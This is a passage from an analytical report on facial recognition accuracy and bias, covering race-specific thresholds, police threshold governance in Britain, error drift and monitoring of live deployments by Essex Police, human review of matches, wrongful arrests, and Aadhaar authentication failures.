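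That estimate extrapolates a trend into a range where the laboratory observed no false positives, so it could be wrong by a large factor. Even so, a rate anywhere near 1 in 240 would be far lower than the 19 per cent estimated for Cognitec at 0.85. In a larger test, NIST's search of 12 million mugshots, Idemia's latest algorithm had the fourth-lowest miss rate in July 2026, with the FPIR held at 3 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition*. That ranking pools all groups, so it does not show whether error rates are equal across them.

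Idemia's algorithm also had gaps between demographic groups outside the error-free range. At a threshold of 2010, the FPIR was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women. At 7727, the software found 90.2 per cent of Black women and 98.3 per cent of Asian men. The police therefore still have to choose the threshold carefully. The same parliamentary letter asked whether they would have to stay within the settings that showed no significant bias.

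Restricting police to settings with "no statistically significant bias" would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. At a threshold of 2212, the false positive identification rate was 3.8 per cent for Black women and 0.8 per cent for Black men, yet the laboratory found no significant difference between groups. A threshold of 3500 is much safer because the test found no false positives there. If police accept a lower threshold to get more leads, they could recreate the problem they had with Cognitec and still comply with the restriction.

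### Separate thresholds for different groups

If one threshold produces different error rates, an agency could give each group its own. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People who are not in the probe picture should face about the same risk of a wrong match, whatever their group.
2. The same score can be weaker evidence in one group than in another, so a single threshold exposes some groups to a higher risk.
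3. Raising the threshold for everyone reduces that risk, but it also loses correct matches in groups that had few false positives to begin with.
4. An agency should not give up those correct matches if it can protect people equally well without doing so.

The agency should therefore set each group's threshold according to that group's own error rate. The Cognitec results show how much this could achieve. All figures in the table are per 1,000 searches, and its averages weight the six groups equally.

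| Policy | Average false positives | Highest group | Average misses | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 31 | Black women, 99 | 9 | White women, 14 |
| 0.85 for everyone | 3 | Black women, 12 | 24 | Black men, 47 |
| 0.85 for Black women and all Asian people, 0.80 for the rest | 4 | Black women, 12 | 12 | Black women, 20 |

Compared with a single threshold of 0.85, the separate thresholds halve the misses and add hardly any false positives. Most of the benefit comes from finding Black men and white people whom the higher threshold would have missed. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the thresholds were fitted to the same data used to measure their effects. Black women also still have the most errors of both kinds. Separate thresholds can correct for scores that run too high in one group, but they can't make an algorithm better at telling that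 group's faces apart.

Setting a different threshold for each ethnic group is difficult in practice because the police often don't know the ethnicity of the person they are trying to identify. They could instead use the ethnicity in each custody record, so that a Black woman's photograph would appear as a candidate only if it scored above 0.85. This would protect the people whom false positives endanger. But records can be wrong or incomplete, and some people fit none of the categories. The laboratory published no separate error rates for the 24 of its 401 volunteers who were of mixed or other ethnicity, so its published results don't show which threshold to use for these groups.

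More groups would also mean less reliable thresholds. The FPIR of 9.9 per cent for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 5 or 15 per cent. The FPIR also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 0.1 per cent for people over 41 and 5.2 per cent for those in their twenties. But dividing the six groups by age would leave some with perhaps a dozen volunteers. Every new version of the software would also require setting the thresholds again.

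The legal objection is more serious. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, and good intentions generally don't justify it. A white man who became a suspect with a score of 0.82 could argue that the police would have ignored the same score for a Black woman. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the use of different cut-off scores by race in employment.

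A defender of separate thresholds could reply that the white man's risk of a wrong match would still be lower than the Black woman's. A single threshold can also be unlawful if it disadvantages one race without adequate justification. These are good reasons to think separate thresholds could be fair, but they may not persuade a court, because a person's treatment would still depend on race.

Some people would object to race-specific thresholds on moral grounds even if the law allowed them. They could argue that equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone, and that a state should not sort suspects by race. The reply is that the number 0.80 has no moral importance of its own. The risk of being wrongly picked out is what matters to an innocent person, and giving everyone the same risk treats them more equally than giving everyone the same threshold. That reply is convincing on the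 first objection but doesn't remove the second, because official racial categories can be put to other uses and people may reasonably distrust a police force that writes them into its software.

The police may be able to equalise the risk without using race. They could compare each custody photograph with thousands of photographs of other people and raise the threshold for those that strangers tend to resemble. A Black woman with an unusual face would then get a lower threshold than one whose photograph produces many false matches. Comparing each of 19 million photographs with those of 10,000 strangers would take 190 billion comparisons, about as many as NIST made for one annex of its 2019 study. But 10,000 comparisons would show only a photograph's typical scores, and the threshold would have to exclude much rarer high scores, so the police would need to test whether the method worked.

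For the Police National Database, a better algorithm with one strict threshold is preferable to separate thresholds by race. It offers larger gains and avoids the legal risk and the need to classify people by race. The case for separate thresholds is stronger where no better algorithm exists and a strict common threshold would cause serious harm by missing people. An agency in that position should obtain explicit legal authority and try adjusting thresholds for individual photographs before it uses race.

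### Who should choose, and what they should publish

According to Jones, one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council. The Home Office issues no guidance on it. In another answer, *Police* (February 2026), Jones said the Home Office had not decided what proportion of misidentifications would be acceptable in live face recognition.

Chief constables should have a say in setting the threshold because they know how missing a suspect can harm an investigation. But they shouldn't decide alone, because the police gain the leads from a low threshold while other people bear most of the risk of a wrong match. In 2024, for example, the forces that wanted more leads could get the decision reversed within weeks, while the people in the custody photographs did not know there was a decision to contest.

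A better arrangement would separate the limit on errors from the choice of threshold. Ministers answerable to Parliament, or an independent body authorised by Parliament, would set the highest acceptable FPIR for any group and say how many misses they would tolerate to meet that limit. The police would then choose a threshold that met the limit on their own database. The limit should be an error rate, because a threshold of 0.85 is strict for Cognitec's software but would let through every candidate from Idemia's. If no threshold met both requirements, the police would have to improve the software or their photographs, or stop using the system for that purpose.

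The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) contains the government's plans, announced in November 2026, to create a statutory framework for police use of face recognition and an independent body able to enforce standards. Parliament could use that legislation to specify who sets the limit.

The police should publish each group's error rates along with the threshold, the software version, the number of images in the database and each group's share of them. They should also report how many actual searches returned a candidate and how many of those candidates were later confirmed by other evidence. When the police change the threshold, they should publish the old and new values, the reason, and the effect they expect on both kinds of error. If they had done this in 2024, outsiders could have judged whether the lost leads were worth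 keeping.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police currently use. The risk of helping suspects avoid recognition would be a weak reason for secrecy, because knowing the threshold is of little use to someone who can't tell what score a security camera's picture of them will receive. The government already publishes the threshold for some live systems. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* records that a camera at the port of Holyhead captured 2,038 faces over three days, using a watchlist of 1,942 people and a threshold of 0.64, and produced no alerts.

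## What changes after a system goes live

A threshold chosen from test results protects people only if the system makes errors in use about as often as it did in the test. Sometimes the test conditions differ from those in which the agency uses the system, so the error rates are different from the first day. In other cases the rates match at first and change later, which is called drift. An agency can correct a mismatched test by testing again in its own conditions. To detect drift, it has to measure error rates repeatedly under the same conditions and compare the results.

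### A test on the street

Essex Police has scanned crowds with Corsight's software since August 2024, looking for wanted and missing people. In February 2025, 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnicities helped to test it, according to the force's own *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). They walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during real deployments. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge University reported the results. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory had found a rate of 89 per cent at the same threshold, so the software missed people in Chelmsford between four and five times as often.

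The laboratory's conditions were easier. It compared its volunteers with photographs taken the same day, in even light and facing the camera directly. Its footage came from bright summer days, while the actors walked past in February. Differences in cameras and settings may also have affected the results. Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory body, urged the force to bring the two teams together to explain why their results differed.

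The lower figure does not show that the software got worse. Jennings dates both tests to the first half of 2025, and the force had no earlier street test of this kind for comparison, so the recognition rate on the street may have been about 50 per cent from the start. A single street test also can't show whether the rate has changed since.

The gap between groups was also wider on the street. Among people on the watchlist who passed the cameras, the software's recognition rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. In the laboratory, the gap had been about 3 points and was not statistically significant. These results may be compatible. Suppose genuine scores follow bell curves, and Black people's scores run a quarter of a standard deviation higher. In good conditions, software that recognises 88 per cent of white people would recognise 92 per cent of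 Black people. If worse conditions lowered everyone's scores until it recognised only 50 per cent of white people, it would recognise 60 per cent of Black people. The gap grows from 4 points to 10 because many more scores lie close to the threshold. A test in good conditions can therefore understate both the number of errors and the gap between groups.

The Cambridge test produced only six false positives. *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying that four of the six involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations. If the errors were independent, four or more would involve Black people by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive". Jennings nevertheless summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications, a stronger claim than six errors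 can support.

Essex had earlier relied on a test that resembled its actual use even less. In an impact assessment, the force promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to equalise false positives. Biometric Update reports that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, which other forces use and whose scores are not comparable with Corsight's.

### What makes error rates drift

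Most causes of drift affect one kind of error more than the other. The table shows which way each cause usually moves the error rates in face recognition. Fraud-scoring models also drift, because people's finances and fraudsters' methods change.

| Change | False positives | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Worse lighting or cameras | More or fewer, depending on the algorithm | More |
| Older reference photographs | Little change | More, especially for people photographed young |
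| Larger database | More, roughly in proportion to its size | Little change |
| Different people in the crowd or on the watchlist | More or fewer | More or fewer |
| Software update | More or fewer | More or fewer |
| Staff start using poorer photographs | More | More |
| Staff lower the threshold | More | Fewer |

If a force's photographs grow older on average, its recognition rate will slowly fall even though the cameras and software stay the same, and this is easy to overlook. In the test from Grother's talk described earlier, an algorithm missed about a fifth of people first photographed as young teenagers and searched ten years later. Jennings cites a 2019 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which warned that misses become more likely when a photograph taken in childhood is more than five years old. Recognition rates will fall most steeply for groups whose members were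 often photographed young. Essex compiles each watchlist shortly before a deployment, but this helps only if a recent photograph exists. The laboratory's figure of 89 per cent doesn't include any effect of ageing, because its photographs were taken the same day.

The database can grow, and false alerts with it, without anyone deciding to accept more errors. Essex Police used a watchlist of 1,322 people in Southend in October 2024. The 2026 deployments listed by the force used watchlists of up to 2,645 people, a size that would roughly double the expected rate of false alerts.

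A shift in the crowd's demographic makeup can change the overall error rate even if each group's rate stays the same. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory measured a false positive rate of 0.54 per cent for Black people and zero for white people. In a crowd made up only of these two groups, the overall rate would quadruple if the Black share rose from 5 to 20 per cent. An agency that monitors only the overall rate might blame the software for an increase caused by moving its van to a town where more of the population is Black.

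### Three false alerts in nine days

On 19 October 2024, officers in Southend approached a member of the public whom the software had wrongly matched to a thumbnail image on the watchlist. The force worked with Corsight to make the software reject such low-quality images, but on 18 August 2025 an image of only 1.9 kilobytes got through and caused another false alert. A false alert on 23 August scored 55.19, just above the threshold. Another, on 26 August, involved a side view of a missing child and scored 75.46, whereas no false alert in the laboratory's test had scored above 61.

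Essex Police attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images. A side view is a poor reference photograph, but this file was 216 kilobytes, more than twice the recommended minimum, so a check on file size would not have stopped it. A slightly higher threshold would not have stopped it either.

Three false alerts in nine days were probably more than bad luck. The force had previously recorded only one false alert in more than 2 million faces scanned. If it scanned 300,000 faces in those nine days, or about one average deployment a day, the probability of three or more false alerts at the earlier rate would be about 1 in 3,000. One false alert is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even if the true rate had been 1 in 500,000, the probability would be only about 1 in 40.

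Essex Police stopped deploying live facial recognition on 26 August 2025 and resumed in April 2026. Published accounts differ on when and why it stopped. Reports in March 2026 made the pause look recent because the Information Commissioner's Office had just revealed it in an audit. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* notes that the last deployment on the force's list was in August. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to the audit, but the audit took place in November, after the deployments had stopped.

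Jennings links the pause on 26 August to the false alerts, while Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* says the force paused after receiving the Cambridge study. Both explanations can be true. The force received the Cambridge report three months before the laboratory's, and the ethics committee discussed both sets of results on 20 November, so the Cambridge report probably arrived by late August. Most likely, the false alerts stopped the deployments and the Cambridge findings prolonged the pause.

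During the pause, the force raised the software's minimum size for searching a live face from 50 pixels to 60 and began to reject watchlist photographs with faces less than 100 pixels wide. The first change should prevent some false alerts, but the software will also miss more wanted people whose faces appear small in the picture.

The force also reconsidered its threshold of 55, which the Cambridge researchers had said could safely be lower. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going above 55, or below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. He said that lowering it to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7 per cent, but that this was not necessarily worth 0.23 per cent more false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55.

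The 1.7 per cent applies only to the few people on the watchlist who walk past, and the 0.23 per cent applies to everyone else. The 0.23 per cent also matches the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000, while Essex's lists average about 2,000. The force had scanned 2.59 million faces by the time of the pause. If the laboratory's rates applied, then with a threshold of 51 and its actual watchlists, the force would have found about 7 more wanted people and had about 66 more false alerts.

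But the force recorded false alerts at only about a twelfth of the rate that the laboratory's results predict. One likely reason is that most people in Essex are white, and no white volunteer set off a false alert in the laboratory's test at threshold 55. At the recorded rate, the lower threshold would have caused about five extra false alerts and found seven more people. The choice of threshold therefore depends on error rates on the street, and the force made it without precise estimates of those rates.

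### Testing updated software

Corsight changed its algorithm in response to the Cambridge results. It told the force that it had reduced the disparity in recognition and was working on further improvements. However, the evidence for threshold 55 comes from tests done before those changes, and Jennings lists no independent accuracy test of the changed version.

A small change in scores can greatly increase the number of false alerts. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false positive rate. If an update adds 3.5 points to the scores of strangers, an unchanged threshold of 55 will produce about twice as many false alerts. Corsight's assurance also does not explain how the disparity shrank, which could happen if the system recognised more white people or if it missed more Black people.

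Updates can bring large improvements, so avoiding them is not a solution. The Police National Database received a new search algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that in Home Office tests the following year, the database returned seven times as many correct matches as before, although false positives were still more common for women than for men and performance varied between racial groups.

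Replaying stored footage is a relatively cheap way to test a new version. The laboratory has used the images it collected in 2022 to test products from NEC, Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight. Because the volunteers are the same each time, a difference between two versions' results cannot come from who took part.

The old footage is less useful for showing how well a system works now. Footage from 2022 can't show the effect of a new camera or of photographs that have aged. Repeating the test also repeats whatever was unusual about the original sample. One woman set off most of the false alerts at threshold 55, and testing new versions on her won't show how common such people are. If the police choose the product that does best with these 401 people, it will probably do somewhat worse with new ones. The laboratory could keep the old footage for comparing versions and recruit new volunteers to estimate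 current error rates.

### What officers can and cannot see

Officers find false alerts by checking them, but they normally have no record of the people the software misses. After the false alert in October 2024, Essex staff replayed that day's footage against the same watchlist at a threshold of 40. The live system had produced alerts for five people, one of them wrongly. The replay produced alerts for nine, and the four additional people appeared to be on the watchlist, although staff could not be sure. If they were, the live system had recognised 4 of 8 wanted people, close to the 50.7 per cent in the Cambridge test four months later. Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the replay would still have missed anyone who scored below 40. But the replay was an early warning that the system might be missing many people. Jennings instead took it to suggest "that there were no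 issues with the software".

Essex Police now plans to review its alerts, stops and outcomes every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity. The reviews can detect a rise in false alerts or unequal treatment after an alert, but they can't measure unequal recognition because the data don't include watchlisted people the software missed. For example, if 20 per cent of correct alerts involve Black people, the watchlist could be 20 per cent Black with equal recognition for everyone, or 17 per cent Black with the software recognising 60 per cent of Black people and 50 per cent of everyone else. Essex Police can't tell which is true because it does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists.

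### What live figures count

Police often report live results as false alerts per face scanned, while critics more often report the share of alerts that were wrong. In 2019, for example, University of Essex researchers found that only 8 of 42 matches in six London trials were correct (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The table gives both measures for more recent deployments.

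| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong or unconfirmed alerts | Share of alerts | Rate per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, to August 2025 | 2,586,230 | About 350 | 4 | 1% | 1 in 647,000 |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 0% | None recorded |
| London railway stations, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | Below 1 in 500,000 |
| Peterborough, May and June 2026 | 56,534 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 in 56,534 |

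The London figures come from Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The software picked out one face from more than half a million, and that match was wrong. The trial did not lead directly to any arrests, but this reveals little about accuracy, because the police can't tell whether wanted people walked past unrecognised or did not use those stations. Software that recognises 90 per cent of wanted people would be unlikely to miss two in a row, while software that recognises half would miss four in a row about 1 time in 16. Sending known volunteers past the cameras would help to show how many people the software misses. British Transport Police announced an extension of the trial in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, so there is still an opportunity to do this.

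A trial as short as Peterborough's can't establish a precise rate of unconfirmed alerts. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) reports only one such alert, so the rate per face could easily be several times higher or lower than 1 in 56,534.

Essex scanned 353,000 faces without a reported false alert. This is better evidence, but it does not show that the update reduced false alerts, because at the force's earlier rate there was a 58 per cent chance of seeing none in that many faces. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 118,000, even if every face counts as an independent trial. The limit is much weaker for smaller groups. If 3 per cent of the faces belonged to Black people, the false alert rate for them could be as high as 1 in 3,500.

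The count of false alerts also depends on how officers record them. In the company announcement that Biometric Update reports, 143 of the 173 alerts led to an intervention. Officers did not confirm the other 30 by stopping the person, so the evidence on whether those alerts were correct is weaker, such as a comparison of pictures. The Essex Police website lists one 2026 deployment with an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert. Officers may have approached the wrong passer-by after a correct alert, or the record may be wrong.

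Even the number of faces is uncertain. The same website gives "more than 108,000" for the first 76 deployments, while Jennings gives 2,586,230. The larger number is more plausible, since Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* had already reported 383,356 match attempts from 38 deployments by early 2025. With the smaller number, four false alerts would mean a rate of 1 in 27,000, about 24 times the rate with the larger number.

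None of these figures includes misses, so the published record would be the same whether the software missed few wanted people or many. If all 173 alerts in 2026 were correct, the software missed about 21 people if it recognised 89 per cent of the wanted people who passed, and about 168 if it recognised 50.7 per cent, as in the Cambridge test.

### How to monitor a live system

The Data Ethics Committee suggested that Essex develop a plan for regular testing. A plan that covers both kinds of error could have six steps:

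1. Before launch, measure each group's error rates on the street at the intended threshold. Essex's Cambridge test took place six months after launch. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, complained that the force's cameras had scanned 2.5 million people before the warnings about bias "have now been borne out".
2. Every month, send a new set of volunteers past the cameras and log each pass. Put some of them on the watchlist, using photographs as old as those of real suspects. Search the footage of all volunteers against a large set of other people's photographs as well, so that false positives are common enough to count.
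3. Record the volunteers' scores by group, including scores below the threshold. If genuine scores have a standard deviation of 10, a fall of 5 points in the average would be clear from about 50 volunteers. Recording only volunteers' scores avoids storing biometric data about passers-by.
4. Plot the results on a control chart, which distinguishes a real change from ordinary variation.
5. After any change to the software, cameras or settings, replay stored footage through the old and new versions, then repeat the street test. Set the threshold again, because the same number may no longer give the same error rates.
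6. State in advance which results will suspend the system, who will make that decision, and what evidence will allow a restart.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, works well for the fourth step because it can raise an alarm after any new result. The tester keeps a running total, which starts at zero, and updates it after each volunteer:

new total = max(0, old total + w).

The value of w depends on how likely the result is at an unacceptable error rate compared with the normal one. Suppose the system normally misses 10 per cent of people on the watchlist, and the agency wants to know if this rises to 20 per cent. A miss adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, to the total, and a correct recognition subtracts about 0.12, because ln(0.80/0.90) is −0.12. A long run of correct recognitions brings the total back to zero.

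The agency might set the alarm threshold at 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If nothing has changed, the average number of volunteers before a false alarm will then be at least 1,000. The chart will signal after about 150 volunteers if the miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, and after about 25 if it jumps to 50 per cent. Each volunteer should count only once, for the reasons given earlier about repeated walks.

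Detecting a change for one group takes the same number of volunteers from that group. If ten of the 50 volunteers each month are Black women, the agency would need more than a year to detect a doubling of misses for them. The agency should recruit more people from the groups it has most reason to worry about. Running six charts also produces about six times as many false alarms, unless the agency raises the alarm level to about 8.7.

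False alerts on real passers-by need a separate rule because they are rare. Essex could suspend its system after three false alerts within 300,000 faces. At the system's long-run false-alert rate, chance alone would trigger this rule about once in 8 million faces, or once in 240 deployments. The three false alerts in August 2025 would probably have triggered it.

The force stopped promptly that time, but Jennings doesn't specify how many false alerts or misses would make it stop again. The force also needs a stated standard for restarting. If the supplier has changed the software, that standard should require at least a new street test with separate results for each group.

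## From a wrong match to a harmed person

Error rates show how often a system is wrong, but not what its mistakes do to anyone. An officer who recognises a false alert for what it is may cost a passer-by a few seconds, while an officer who believes it may put the passer-by in a cell. An outcome gap between two groups therefore depends on more than the algorithm. For any one kind of error, the expected harm to a group is

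harm = checks × error rate × share of errors not caught × average cost of an uncaught error.

Because the factors multiply, modest differences in several of them can produce a large gap. The table shows an invented city in which two groups of equal size have the same false positive identification rate (FPIR).

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for people not in the database | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 |
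| FPIR | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of wrong matches that reviewers accept | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Average time in custody after an accepted wrong match | 2 hours | 3 hours | 1.5 |
| Total time in custody | 2 hours | 30 hours | 15 |

An audit of error rates would find nothing wrong with this system. Halving the algorithm's errors would halve the harm to both groups but leave the ratio at 15, while searching for both groups equally often would cut the ratio to 3.

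### Who the police search for

The National Physical Laboratory studied the first factor, the number of checks, in its report on the Cognitec software. Because a wrong match mainly endangers the person whose custody photograph comes up, the laboratory counted the wrong candidates from each group. It then weighted the searches to estimate the results if the people searched for had the same mix of groups as the population or as the people police arrest.

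The next table shows the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. The arrest shares come from the 2020 to 2022 figures the laboratory used.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong candidates, equal searches for each group | Share of wrong candidates, searches in line with arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 37% | 9% |
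| Black men | 8.6% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 4% | 29% |

When the searches were split equally between groups, 34 per cent of searches for someone not in the database returned a wrong candidate, and Black women were the largest group among those candidates. When the searches matched each group's share of arrests, with the same algorithm and threshold, 13 per cent returned a wrong candidate, and white men were the largest group. Per 1,000 searches for someone not in the database, the number of Black women wrongly put at the top of a list falls from about 126 to 12, while the number of white men rises from about 14 to 38. The laboratory concludes that the make-up of the searches can affect equitability more than the algorithm's bias does.

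This is a fair correction to anyone who reads the 37 per cent as a description of everyday police work, but the algorithm's error gap remains. Black women account for 1 per cent of the searches in the last column but 9 per cent of the wrong candidates. Relative to the number of searches, they appear as wrong candidates about 20 times as often as white men.

The comparison changes when wrong candidates are counted per person in the database instead of per search. The test database held equal numbers of images from each group, so if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, a stored image of a white man would be about three times as likely to come up wrongly as one of a Black woman. Asian men had high rates by both measures. Their images would come up wrongly nearly as often as those of white men, even though police would search for Asian men only about a tenth as often.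 An auditor who reports a gap in wrong candidates should say whether it is per search or per person stored, because a group can be worse off by one measure and better off by the other.

Searches sometimes wrongly return people from a different group than the person in the picture. Based on the published error rates, if every wrong candidate had belonged to the same group as the person in the picture, white men would have made up about 42 per cent of the wrong candidates in the last column, not 29. This suggests that about a third of the wrong candidates in searches for white men were not white men. That share would probably be smaller in the national database, which contains far more white men.

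The finding also doesn't relieve the police of responsibility, because they decide which crimes to investigate with face recognition and which pictures to submit. Raising the threshold only partly solves the problem. The laboratory found that it reduced wrong candidates for every group but widened the relative imbalance between them.

### What inspectors found

British ministers rely on human reviewers to catch the Cognitec software's wrong matches. The laboratory did not test these reviewers, so its report can't show whether they remove the gap. The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches.

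*Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 findings. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. In some cases, officers relied too heavily on a possible match and did too few other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which left everyone in them exposed to wrong matches.

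About 216,000 searches returned a possible match, but that figure doesn't show how many were right. Scottish figures suggest the share may be small. A review published by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or 2 per cent. If the same share applied to all 291,341 searches, about 5,900 would have produced a useful match, and reviewers would have had to reject every candidate in the other 210,000 searches that returned a possible match. Wrongly accepting a candidate in 1 per cent of those would create 2,100 false leads a year. The true figure could be very different, because the Scottish searches included a database of child abuse images and many of Scotland's custody photographs were of poor quality.

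Missing records also weaken the police's main reassurance, that they know of no one harmed by a wrong match. A force that doesn't record why it suspected someone can't later count how often the software was to blame. In the APCC statement, the elected police commissioners attributed the absence of known harm to luck more than design. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, the data protection regulator's 2026 audits found that forces complied with the rules less well in retrospective searches than in live face recognition, and needed better record keeping, training and senior oversight.

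### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In several of the US wrongful arrests documented by FAS, an ordinary check of the evidence would have cleared the person. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months behind bars for an assault after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police had no good evidence to support the match, and he needed two years to clear his name.

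A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home. Gatlin's wrong match kept him in custody more than a thousand times as long as Woodruff's kept her. An audit that counts each wrongful arrest as one error misses most of this difference.

In some cases, police also made suggestive remarks that led witnesses to confirm the software's match. Such a confirmation adds little evidence because the software selects people who look like the suspect, and a witness may well pick out an innocent candidate for the same reason. Location records or purchases are better checks because they don't depend on the person's face.

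FAS reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in their first five years of using it, and nobody knows how many of those people were innocent. A suspect who never learns that software suggested their name is unlikely to be included in a count of the software's errors.

Some critics would reject face recognition even with better checks. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) sets out the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. Measuring the harm from errors can't settle that objection, because a state could use even a perfectly accurate system to follow people it has no good reason to watch.

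### Why human review may leave the gap in place

Review reduces the number of people harmed, but it narrows the ratio between groups only if reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in the group with more errors. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software returned wrong candidates in 99 of every 1,000 non-mated searches for Black women and about 1 in 1,000 for white women. If reviewers rejected 90 per cent of the wrong candidates in both groups, about 9.9 and 0.1 per 1,000 searches would remain, and the ratio would still be about 99. To equalise the rates, reviewers who caught 90 per cent of the errors for white women would have to catch 99.9 per cent of those for Black women.

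Experiments give little reason to expect such performance. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the tests with adult faces and more than 60 per cent of those with children's faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist examiners with extensive training did 20 percentage points better, so training and selection can help.

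Reviewers also rarely judge a pair of faces independently, because they know the software has already matched them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some also saw an earlier decision about whether the two pictures showed the same person. That decision influenced their ratings by about the same amount whether they believed it came from a computer or a human.

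Human reviewers also make more errors with some groups than with others. Megreya, White and Burton (2011), in *The other-race effect does not rely on memory*, had British and Egyptian viewers match photographs shown at the same time, so nobody had to remember a face. Both groups were worse at matching faces of the other race. If the same is true of police reviewers, review by a mostly white staff could increase the ratio of Black to white error rates even as it reduced the total number of errors. The experiment did not use candidates chosen by an algorithm, so it can't show how large this effect would be.

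A second reviewer helps less than if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, because the candidates on a list all resemble the person in the picture and some are much harder to rule out than others. If two officers each catch 90 per cent of wrong candidates and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. Now suppose a fifth of the cases are hard, and each officer catches 99 per cent of the easy cases but only 54 per cent of the hard ones. Each officer still catches 90 per cent overall, but about 4 per cent of wrong candidates get past both. FAS likewise doubts that a human check is enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors occur on the difficult cases.

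Police could test their own reviewers by adding searches for volunteers who are not in the database to the ordinary workload, without telling the reviewers. They could then record how often reviewers accept a wrong candidate from each group. With 100 wrong candidates per group and a true acceptance rate of 10 per cent, the measured rate would usually be within 6 percentage points of that. This is precise enough to identify a reviewer who accepts a third of wrong candidates, but not one who accepts slightly more from one group than from another. Police should end each test before anyone acts on a false lead.

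### When a system refuses the right person

A false positive harms people by drawing attention to them. In welfare programmes, the more common danger is a false non-match, which denies people something they are entitled to. The largest example is India's Aadhaar programme, which has given more than a billion people a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Many of the shops that distribute subsidised grain check a customer's fingerprint against the programme's central record before handing over the month's ration.

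In 2018, the head of the agency that runs Aadhaar told India's Supreme Court that about 12 per cent of authentications for government services failed. The Indian government's *Economic Survey 2016-17* showed that failure rates varied widely by state, from 49 per cent in Jharkhand and 37 per cent in Rajasthan to 6 per cent in Gujarat. These are not strictly false non-match rates, because failures can also result from a poor connection or a faulty scanner, but the cause makes no difference to the person being authenticated.

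A failure rate per attempt does not show how many people go without food, because people can try again. If everyone had the same 12 per cent chance of failing each time, only about 1 person in 580 would fail three times in a row. But some people, such as labourers and older people with worn fingerprints, tend to fail repeatedly. Suppose 2 per cent of people always fail and everyone else fails about 10 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is still about 12 per cent, but now about 1 person in 48 fails all three attempts. An agency therefore needs to count the people it turns away as well as the failed attempts.

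Equal error rates can also lead to unequal harm. Any registered member of a household can usually authenticate for the whole family. If each adult independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to authenticate, a household of three adults loses its ration about 1 time in 8,000, while someone who lives alone loses it 1 time in 20. An elderly widow who lives alone may therefore face a far greater risk than a younger relative in a larger household, even if their fingerprints are equally readable.

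### Two field experiments

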